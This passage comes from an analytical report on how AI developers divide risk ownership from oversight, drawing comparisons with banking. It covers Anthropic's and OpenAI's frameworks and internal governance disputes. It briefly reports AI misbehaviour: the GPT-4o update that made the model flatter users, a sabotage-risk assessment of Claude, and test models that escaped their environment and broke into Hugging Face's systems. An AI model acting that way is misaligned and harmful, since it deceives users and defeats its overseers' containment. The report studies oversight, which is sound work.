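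The law also gives some employees a way to bypass their managers. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains that large developers must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously within the company, and may not retaliate against them. These protections might have helped someone like the Wells Fargo executive whom Tolstedt told to stop talking to the chief risk officer, but they don't make anyone responsible for looking for problems.

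The Code describes in some detail who should do what, but it is voluntary, and CSET criticised it for requiring companies to publish little about their safety processes. SB 53 is binding and requires publication, but lets each company decide its own structure.

### SaferAI's framework

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, separates the lines more as banks do. Senior managers own specific risks and make the decisions. A chief risk officer, with a central team, runs the risk management process and challenges those managers, but is "importantly not a risk owner". The board and auditors check both. The framework also covers the company's culture and what the company tells the public.

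Its *risk register*, a regularly updated list of risks, shows how ownership would work from day to day. Each entry names the person responsible for a risk and pairs a warning sign with a required safeguard. For example, the warning sign might be a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and the safeguard might be a filter that blocks a given share of harmful requests. If the score passes a certain level, the owner has to make sure the filter blocks that share, and the chief risk officer's team tracks whether it does.

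SaferAI's proposal is stricter than SB 53 and, unlike the Code, explicitly rules out a chief risk officer who makes the risk decisions. It is less clear about how much power the chief risk officer has. The officer advises and challenges while senior managers decide, and bank managers often ignored people in that position. The framework does call for clear rules on when to proceed and when to stop, which could protect the officer if the company agrees on them before anyone has committed to a release date. Its account of governance also doesn't settle which line researchers belong to if they both build and judge safeguards.

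### Does the banking structure fit?

The main reason to separate the lines in banks applies equally to AI companies, since CSET warns that commercial interests might get in the way of caution there too. However, Schuett warns that evidence from other industries may not carry over, because AI companies concentrate on research and their technology creates a broader range of risks. At least six differences are relevant, and most make one part of the structure harder to operate and another more necessary.

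Banks have records of millions of loans, including those that were not repaid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that data on rare but severe AI harms are sparse or absent, and that there is no relevant history for the risk of humans losing control of a model. Developers rely heavily on capability tests, which measure what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. The results can depend on how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use.

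This weakens the overseers' ability to challenge an estimate with evidence, and it also makes it hard to tell whether the overseers are any good. A company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If better oversight cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, that rises to 99%, so a decade without a catastrophe would barely distinguish a company with the better oversight from one without it.

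But a lack of data makes it more important that someone outside the product team chooses the assumptions. Silicon Valley Bank brought its measured risk back within its limit by changing one assumption about depositors, and AI risk estimates contain many more disputable assumptions. A second reviewer may still add little, as with the Swiss credit ratings, because AI risk assessments rely on judgement even more than those ratings do.

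Banks and AI developers also differ in who gets hurt. A bank's shareholders usually bear the first losses on a bad loan, so its board has a selfish reason to want a good risk function. The catastrophes that SB 53 covers involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, and most of the victims could be people with no connection to the developer. That weakens the case for letting the board decide which risks to accept, because it has the authority to risk the company's money but a much weaker claim to accept danger on behalf of strangers. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas under the EU Code each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk.

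Independent overseers are more necessary when a risk threatens outsiders, because the people who own the risk have less to lose. Schuett observes, however, that risk teams at large technology companies mostly deal with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. He would still rather expand those teams than create a separate one for AI, to avoid spreading responsibility too widely. An expanded team could easily keep treating a danger to the public as a public relations problem unless the company explicitly made preventing harm to outsiders part of the team's job.

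AI risks can also arise before there is a product, whereas a bank can't lose money on a loan it hasn't made. Thieves could steal a model that no customer has used, and the developer's own staff may give it access to important systems. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use the most advanced models internally before releasing them, and that little is known about how they decide to do so. A review just before public release comes too late for these risks, and a product manager is the wrong owner if there is no product yet. Someone in research needs to own the risk from the start of training.

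The example framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what earlier oversight might involve. In it, the developer starts assessing risk when the main training run begins and runs lighter tests at several later points, including before it gives more teams access to the model, lets the model use new tools or relies on it for significant internal operations. METR presents the framework as a sample based mainly on the EU Code, not as its recommendation.

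Frequent releases put more pressure on the overseers. If a thorough review takes three weeks and the company changes its model every two, the reviewers will always be examining an old version. They can hold up every change, which will make them unpopular, or let most changes through. Fast releases therefore make it more important for the owners to run good routine checks themselves and for the overseers to set standards early. SaferAI's framework puts most risk work before the final training run because strong safeguards take a long time to build and people are tempted to compromise when a deadline is near. Early planning can't replace later tests, however, because a model may have abilities nobody predicted.

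Bank overseers may also get some support from a regulator. APRA forced Commonwealth Bank to fix its risk management, although the Federal Reserve was too slow to save Silicon Valley Bank. AI developers have faced much less supervision. When the EU published its Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody in its AI Office was assigned to track the latest developments. With less support from regulators, a developer's overseers depend more on the board and internal audit, but both are part of the company and may share its enthusiasm for the next model.

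The shortage of experts is the hardest difference to deal with. A bank can hire a credit officer from a competitor, but few people know how to draw out an advanced model's dangerous abilities, and many of them work alongside the people who build it. Outsiders are only a partial solution. Ziosi and colleagues report that the ability to do rigorous external evaluations is concentrated in a handful of organisations, which may depend on the developer for money and access.

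Strict separation could produce overseers who are independent but don't understand what they are reviewing, while leaving all the experts with the builders could produce overseers who understand the work but aren't independent. A company with 40 safety researchers could instead move six of them into a review group for two years, under an executive who doesn't run research or products, and bar them from judging anything they had recently helped to build. The builders would lose 15% of their safety staff, which matters if those people would otherwise have been making the model safer. The reviewers might also go easy on former colleagues they expected to rejoin, so their pay and next job shouldn't depend on the head of research.

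## How do AI developers divide ownership and oversight today?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Other staff assess the risk first and comment on the assessment, so both companies have something like a bank's second line. But neither company's main public framework names an executive who owns a particular risk. At Anthropic, one officer also has duties that a bank would divide between owners and overseers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published less detail about who decides.

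### Anthropic: two people decide

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two safety frameworks. It published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet a requirement of a California law, SB 53. According to Anthropic's summary, this framework covers how the company grades dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The other framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary and deals with catastrophic risks. It reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2.

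Anthropic's voluntary policy sets out who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some outsiders to review it too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. After approving the report, they send it to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

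They must also send the directors the internal feedback, which is useful because it lets directors see objections that the two decision-makers rejected. Wells Fargo's directors had no such rule to protect them when managers withheld the number of employees dismissed.

Anthropic had different people write and review *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk that Claude models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. Four named people wrote the report and two others wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published along with an outside review by METR. Naming everyone makes it easier to tell who is responsible for the assessment and who for challenging it. But the internal reviewers were still judging their colleagues' work on their employer's products.

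In an unusual step, Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment is the problem of models pursuing aims their developer would reject. The writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Claude's review raised one of his concerns, which is that a company tends to optimize for a measure it knows it will use. A model can evidently find weak points in an argument, but it can't give an independent opinion on whether models like itself are trustworthy, because if the assessment is wrong, the reviewer may have the fault that Anthropic missed.

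### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, and so is one of the people who accept the risk. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it and makes sure the work has enough resources. In a bank, most of those duties would belong to the second line. Staff who think the company has broken the policy also report to the officer.

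In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. The policy does not name the current officer or bar the officer from running research. A chief science officer who approves a new model may therefore be accepting risks from research he directs or has encouraged.

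There is a reasonable case for choosing someone like Kaplan. He understands the models, and a co-founder has the standing to object when a less senior risk manager might keep quiet. The risk staff at Société Générale had neither advantage. Effective challenge requires competence, standing and independence, and only his independence is in doubt.

The policy also provides no way to settle a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. It gives the decision to both of them, which suggests that either could block a plan. It doesn't specify who the officer reports to. If that is the chief executive, as seems likely, an officer who refused to approve a release would be refusing the person who could replace them. Peter Weiland was in a similar position at JPMorgan.

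Anthropic has anticipated part of this problem by letting staff take complaints to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer to a board member. The company also protects complainants from retaliation and gives the board quarterly updates. These rules help more when someone breaks the policy than when the officer follows it but makes a poor judgement.

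The officer has an especially large role between Risk Reports, which don't accompany every release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy doesn't state that this analysis must go through the same internal criticism and notice to the board. For models that staff use internally, the next Risk Report must explain any important decisions made since the last report and whether they still look reasonable. This is a good way to learn from mistakes, but it happens after staff have begun using the model.

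These two decision-makers also have more discretion than they once did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It kept some commitments to delay, which depend on what its competitors are doing. Otherwise, it has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. A fixed rule is easier to check than a judgement about risks and benefits, so it now matters more who makes that judgement.

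The chief executive can delay releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is evidence that Anthropic will delay a product, but it doesn't show whether the officer or the board could have imposed the same delay on a chief executive who opposed it.

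### When the board and the trust must approve

The chief executive and the officer lose the final say in one situation. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by the argument that a release adds little danger because rival models already pose similar risks. For example, Anthropic might argue this about a new model that would noticeably help people make a biological weapon, if rival models already give almost as much help.

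This argument deserves suspicion because every developer can use it. Each company may be correct that its own model adds little while the total danger keeps growing. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison with competitors played a "major role". It will probably be the chief executive and the officer, since they handle the report first, and they would then be deciding whether to give up their own authority. The board and the trust could object when they read the report, but the chief executive and the officer would already have approved it.

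How much of a check the board and trust provide depends partly on who controls them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board that oversees his own risk decisions, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs it. Directors elected by the trust should still outnumber them.

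Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is sceptical of the trust. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The second criticism may matter more from day to day, because trustees who can't judge a technical argument will have to rely on the people who wrote it, as bank directors often do.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time. Otherwise, an outside review is compulsory only if a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Even then, the reviewers receive the report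 within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the officer may have made their decision by the time the reviewers comment, so the review is more likely to influence their next decision. Anthropic hopes that outside reviews will eventually be finished before the board and trust read the report.

The board has a clearer role in changing the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. In May and July 2026 Anthropic reworded two of its danger thresholds, one for novel biological and chemical weapons and one for automated research. Mowshowitz accepts that some changes are justified, but he expects any leading developer to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both lowered their measured risk by changing how they measured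 it. A board vote makes it harder to do this quietly, provided the directors ask whether the change would benefit a pending release.

Anthropic also has a second line in the ordinary sense, for legal compliance. It advertised for an AI compliance officer with "second-line" duties who would report to the Head of Integrity & Compliance. The officer would maintain the controls that keep the company within AI law, have them tested on a schedule and review documents for regulators. The role covers whether Anthropic did what it told regulators it would do. The scaling officer and the chief executive still seem to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

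### OpenAI: a clear adviser and unnamed owners

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

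A senior manager therefore accepts the risk, and the advisers don't have to own it. This avoids the confusion over ownership at Berg's bank, but a chief executive can still ignore a good recommendation.

The company's legal framework is much vaguer about which people are responsible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Its section on allocating responsibility for managing risk has only four short paragraphs. OpenAI OpCo LLC, a subsidiary, is responsible for complying with SB 53. Another subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its board carries out "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. The section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

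Those four paragraphs mention no one below the level of the Irish board. A subsidiary can be legally liable, but a person has to notice that a filter is failing or decide to delay a launch. After an incident, OpenAI might know which company broke the law but still have to work out which manager should have prevented it. Commonwealth Bank had this problem with its money laundering controls.

The rules for accepting risk have the same gap. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce it enough. Using advice from the Safety Advisory Group, it also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This is good practice because it gives overseers something specific to watch for, but the framework doesn't identify who signs the record.

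Most of the job titles appear in the rules for updating the document. The heads of safety systems and preparedness may propose changes, as may the chief compliance officer, the chief information security officer, the general counsel, the Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership. The legal function manages the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes then go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight". Anthropic's directors must approve changes to its voluntary policy, but it isn't clear that OpenAI's directors have the same power over this framework.

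The Irish board's power over releases is also uncertain. Because OpenAI Ireland provides the company's models in the EU, its directors could presumably refuse to offer one there. The framework doesn't explain how they would do so if the chief executive had already approved the release, or where they would get their own evidence. A parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors and supplies their information.

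OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its framework for the EU, so the fuller, unpublished version may name risk owners. OpenAI may have left individuals out of the public version because names change and people could be harassed. Those reasons don't apply to job titles, which OpenAI lists when explaining who can propose an edit.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the frameworks that the other four companies published in 2025 may have changed in important ways since then.

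Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, when a model reached a warning level for a dangerous capability, councils such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led that council. A council can bring together people who know different parts of a problem, but if all its members approve a plan, each can later blame the others. Google DeepMind would need to name someone to carry out the plan and answer for the result.

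Microsoft's framework of February 2025 gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They were to receive the test results and a recommendation setting out the case that the safeguards were adequate and the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. They also had to judge whether staff had made a good-faith effort to find out what the model could do. The framework was also subject to Microsoft's normal internal audit and board oversight.

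This arrangement looks more like a bank's than the other companies' do. But if the governance executives are overseers, they are also accepting the risk, as the risk managers did at Berg's bank. Product leaders might then see a dangerous release as the governance programme's mistake.

Meta's 2025 framework gave release decisions to a leadership team. Research and product teams would first review the remaining risk, joined as needed by reviewers from other disciplines. The leaders could then approve the release, ask for more testing or require better safeguards. The people who built a model would therefore help review it, as risk owners normally do, but the framework gave little detail about who would challenge them.

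xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the only one of the six to use the banks' own term. In its August 2025 framework it stated that it intended to designate "risk owners" to reduce the risks it had identified, for example one for weapons of mass destruction, one for cyberattacks and one for loss of control. This is closer to naming the person who answers than anything in OpenAI's legal framework. However, it expressed an intention, and the framework did not describe a separate group with the power to challenge the owners.

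However, Musk later said, according to Mowshowitz, that xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. Musk is right that the people who build a model should feel responsible for its dangers. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks a company also needs a safety department, because if nobody in particular is responsible, the company can spread the blame across everyone when something goes wrong.

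### The six companies compared

The table describes each company's published arrangements, using the 2025 frameworks for the last four. "Not stated" means the framework gives no clear answer, though the company may well have one internally.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who drafts the risk assessment? | In-house experts | Internal staff; no role named | No role named | No role named | No role named | No role named |
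| Who recommends? | No single adviser; colleagues give feedback | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated | Staff, to governance executives | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Not stated |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | Councils | Governance executives or delegates | Leadership team | Not stated |
| Who else can delay or overrule? | Board and trust, if comparison with competitors plays a major role | Board | Not stated | Board oversight; specific powers not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
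| To whom does the safety lead report? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who gives assurance? | Outside firm checks procedures about once a year | No auditor named; company assesses its own framework yearly | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework works | Internal audit | Not stated | Not stated |

The row on reporting lines is the most disappointing because outsiders can't check whether a safety lead is in the same weak position as the risk officers at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo.

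Anthropic's yearly outside check also covers less than the word "assurance" may suggest. The reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic would pass even if the experts wrote a weak assessment, as long as colleagues commented on it and the chief executive and the officer approved it on time.

A more demanding test, from Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, is whether the executive who monitors risk also runs research or products. Meta didn't sign the Code, so for Meta the test is only a point of comparison.

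Anthropic would not fit the suggested arrangement if its scaling officer held the oversight role while running research. It might fit if the Head of Integrity & Compliance held the role instead, but that person would need to conduct or check assessments of what the models can do, as well as of legal compliance. OpenAI has a similar choice between its chief compliance officer, who would probably be far enough from research, and its head of safety systems, who might supervise people who build safeguards. The arrangement doesn't clearly forbid such supervision.

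Whether Google DeepMind separates risk ownership from oversight depends on whether its chief AGI scientist counts as running research, and on whether the council he led did the monitoring. Microsoft's framework comes closest to separating them because its decision-makers are responsible for AI governance, but it doesn't rule out their also having product duties. xAI planned to name risk owners, which covers a different part of the measure, and did not identify the supporting executive.

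None of this shows that a signatory has broken the Code, since the suggested arrangement is optional and regulators may have seen documents that the public hasn't. But readers can't tell from the public texts of any of the six whether the person checking the risk is also responsible for creating it.

### What the ratings measure

In 2025 SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Risk governance was one of four areas scored, alongside identifying, analysing and reducing risks. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic highest and OpenAI second at 33%. Meta scored 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Much of what SaferAI looked for was missing from all twelve frameworks, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

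In December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The panel used 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received an overall C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI and Meta each received a D, and Microsoft was not graded.

Both assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the other companies, but found that none was doing well. They differed on Google DeepMind, which scored below Meta in SaferAI's assessment and clearly above it in the institute's. SaferAI graded only the frameworks, whereas the institute also considered factors such as how models performed on safety tests and how companies answered its survey. Both sets of grades came before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its legal framework, so neither covers the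 current documents.

Both also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Grading documents is still worthwhile, because a company that has never written down who decides is unlikely to be clear about it in a crisis. But a developer could raise its score by publishing a page that names an owner for each risk, without giving those owners any time or authority. Someone grading Wells Fargo's organisation chart in 2013, for example, would have had little reason to mark it down.

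## What happened when the division was tested inside AI companies?

Published frameworks set out who is supposed to decide, but outsiders rarely learn what happens when a reviewer's doubts could hold up a launch. Most of the available evidence concerns OpenAI, where a lawsuit, a candid review of a bad update and a series of leaks have revealed some of the internal disputes. Meta's changes to its product reviews are another case. The people who wanted to go ahead mostly did so, usually because the reviewers lacked information, a relevant test or a clear right to object. But OpenAI's board committee has delayed at least two models.

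### The joint safety board, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. By Microsoft's account, the companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later use in products. The board reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4. It was meant to oversee the risk, which belonged to the people running a release or trial at either company.

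*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book excerpt by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey that describes two problems with this arrangement. In the winter of 2022, chief executive Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that the joint board had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Hagey relied on insiders for these accounts, and no public record from the joint board confirms them.

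Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a third episode under oath in a recorded deposition, which a court heard in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), she had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account differed from Altman's.

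The testimony is strong evidence that two senior executives received different accounts of what the rules required. It doesn't establish that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon, or that the model was released without a review. The witnesses and lawyers also had interests of their own. Murati and Musk now run rival companies, and Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When one of Musk's lawyers asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

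The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Their complaint was about his honesty in general, not one safety review. But Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the company, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman returned within days, after staff objected and Microsoft intervened.

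One advantage of the joint board was that an executive at one company can't easily pressure reviewers employed by another. But OpenAI's directors apparently heard about its decisions from Altman, the chief executive, who had the most to gain from a quick release. The directors wouldn't have had to rely on Altman's memory or honesty if the reviewers had sent them each decision directly.

### The update that users liked, April 2025

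On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

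Before the launch, OpenAI had several sources of evidence:

| Check | What it found | Could it have caught the problem? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results | Not reliably; none specifically measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Did not stop the launch | Unlikely; they focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Only if users disliked being flattered |
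| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Partly; they worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because some testers felt uneasy about it. It launched the model and later called this "the wrong call". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying whether users became emotionally reliant on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

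The user trial, one of the main checks on the training, was weaker than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users rate flattering answers highly, training on those ratings will make a model flatter more, and a trial that uses the same kind of ratings will then score the model well for it.

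OpenAI's review does not identify who owned the risk or made the decision. It describes the testers as "experienced model designers", which makes them closer to a product team checking its own work than to an independent risk function. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a separate overseer objects. It is better evidence that overseers can have no effect if their standards leave out the danger that matters, because the team that could block a launch was mostly looking for other problems.

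There is a reasonable defence of the decision to launch. The testers' unease was vague, and a company that stopped every update that felt slightly wrong would release very little. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. But the company could have waited a few days, without cancelling the update, while someone worked out what was bothering the testers. The problem became clear after two days of real use, and withdrawing the update took about another day.

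Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block one. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgements, even when the metrics look good. This is a substantial change on paper, because OpenAI had previously overridden such judgements. The company did not say who would decide whether a tester's concern was serious enough to block a launch.

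### The Preparedness team, summer 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them, so it both oversaw risk and, to some extent, built safeguards. The first major opportunity to use the team's framework came with GPT-4o in 2024. According to Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. The employees expected the model to pass, but many thought the company was treating the process as an afterthought.

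In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

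The Next Web, which admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, points out that nobody disputes the division of work by subject. The two accounts differ on whether the people doing that work still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to studying the effects of self-improving AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July.

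Spreading the experts out has advantages. A biologist who works with the engineers can learn early about a model's new ability, while a central team may hear of it only when the model is nearly finished. Staff can also file warnings with a central team and then forget them. The Next Web notes that many security departments have moved specialists closer to engineers for these reasons. If each subject has its own lead, it should also be easier to tell who missed a biological risk than if ten people shared the whole assessment.

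The main argument for a separate team is that dangers can cross subjects. Suppose one lead finds a model slightly better at hacking and another finds it slightly better at speeding up AI research. Each result might be tolerable alone, but a model that can break into computers and improve its successors could be much more dangerous, so somebody has to consider the two results together. At Commonwealth Bank, risks that crossed several business units were the most likely to have no owner.

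A separate team is also easier to hold responsible, and its members have colleagues who will support them when they object. A single biology expert among engineers who want to finish a model may find it hard to keep objecting.

OpenAI could get most of both benefits if the leads work beside the engineers but answer to Jain, who combines their findings. This works only if Jain is independent. The Next Web reports that OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation in July. If Jain reports to the head of research, all three leads ultimately answer to the person whose models they assess. Zhivitskaya heard the same complaint about risk functions in banks.

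OpenAI slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the level the company calls critical. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still restrain a model after the reorganisation. But the company didn't say who made the decision, so the slowdown isn't evidence for either structure. The new leads may have insisted on it, or senior executives may have acted because the company was already under pressure.

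### The dispute over OpenAI's safety committee

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics then asked what the Safety and Security Committee had been doing. The committee is part of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it can require safeguards or stop a release.

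The most detailed criticism came in September from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign involving lawyers and AI policy advocates. It argued that a committee with these powers should have known about earlier failures to contain models and should have had the staff to investigate them. It did not accuse the committee of ignoring a particular warning, because it could not find out whether the committee had received one. It asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee learned of each incident, how it responded, and how much money, staff and access to technology the committee had.

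Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own. Every director of the nonprofit except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It had not yet done so by September, though the deadline was late October.

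OpenAI answered that the committee would oversee the investigation into the incident. That is a sensible job for it, but the critics were asking about the months before the incident. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified earlier in the year that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. Under the three lines model, he would be right that the company should own the risk, but his description leaves out the nonprofit's job of checking how well the company does so.

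Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said that nobody had resisted. His testimony is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that an overseer changed a release decision. Outsiders don't know which models were delayed, for how long or why, so they can't tell whether the committee found serious faults or only needed more time to review the documents.

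Not For Private Gain also criticised the standard the committee was supposed to enforce. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set no safeguards for models that reached a critical level of danger, so the company had planned to update it before any model did. OpenAI then classified a model as critical for hacking before making the update. It said on August 18 that it would revise the framework and slow some training in the meantime. Without a written standard, an overseer has to argue for each safeguard when the company most wants to proceed.

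The dispute grew in October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the incident, Korbak as the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

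The researchers disputed this in a letter to the committee and two other groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the company's existing norms and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Wang said she had already asked IT to remove her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email there, and that she reported it within minutes. The researchers denied leaking a story to the press and warned that the firings would make other staff afraid to raise concerns.

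Outsiders can't settle who was right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as showing the risks of self-regulation. That claim goes too far if the three did mishandle information, since companies have good reasons to protect secrets. But even justified firings could discourage other reviewers. If staff don't know which conversations with outsiders could get them fired, some will avoid useful ones. The clear written rules the researchers requested would help OpenAI as well.

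Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR, but it didn't. In November the company named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its work from inside, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

### Meta's product reviews

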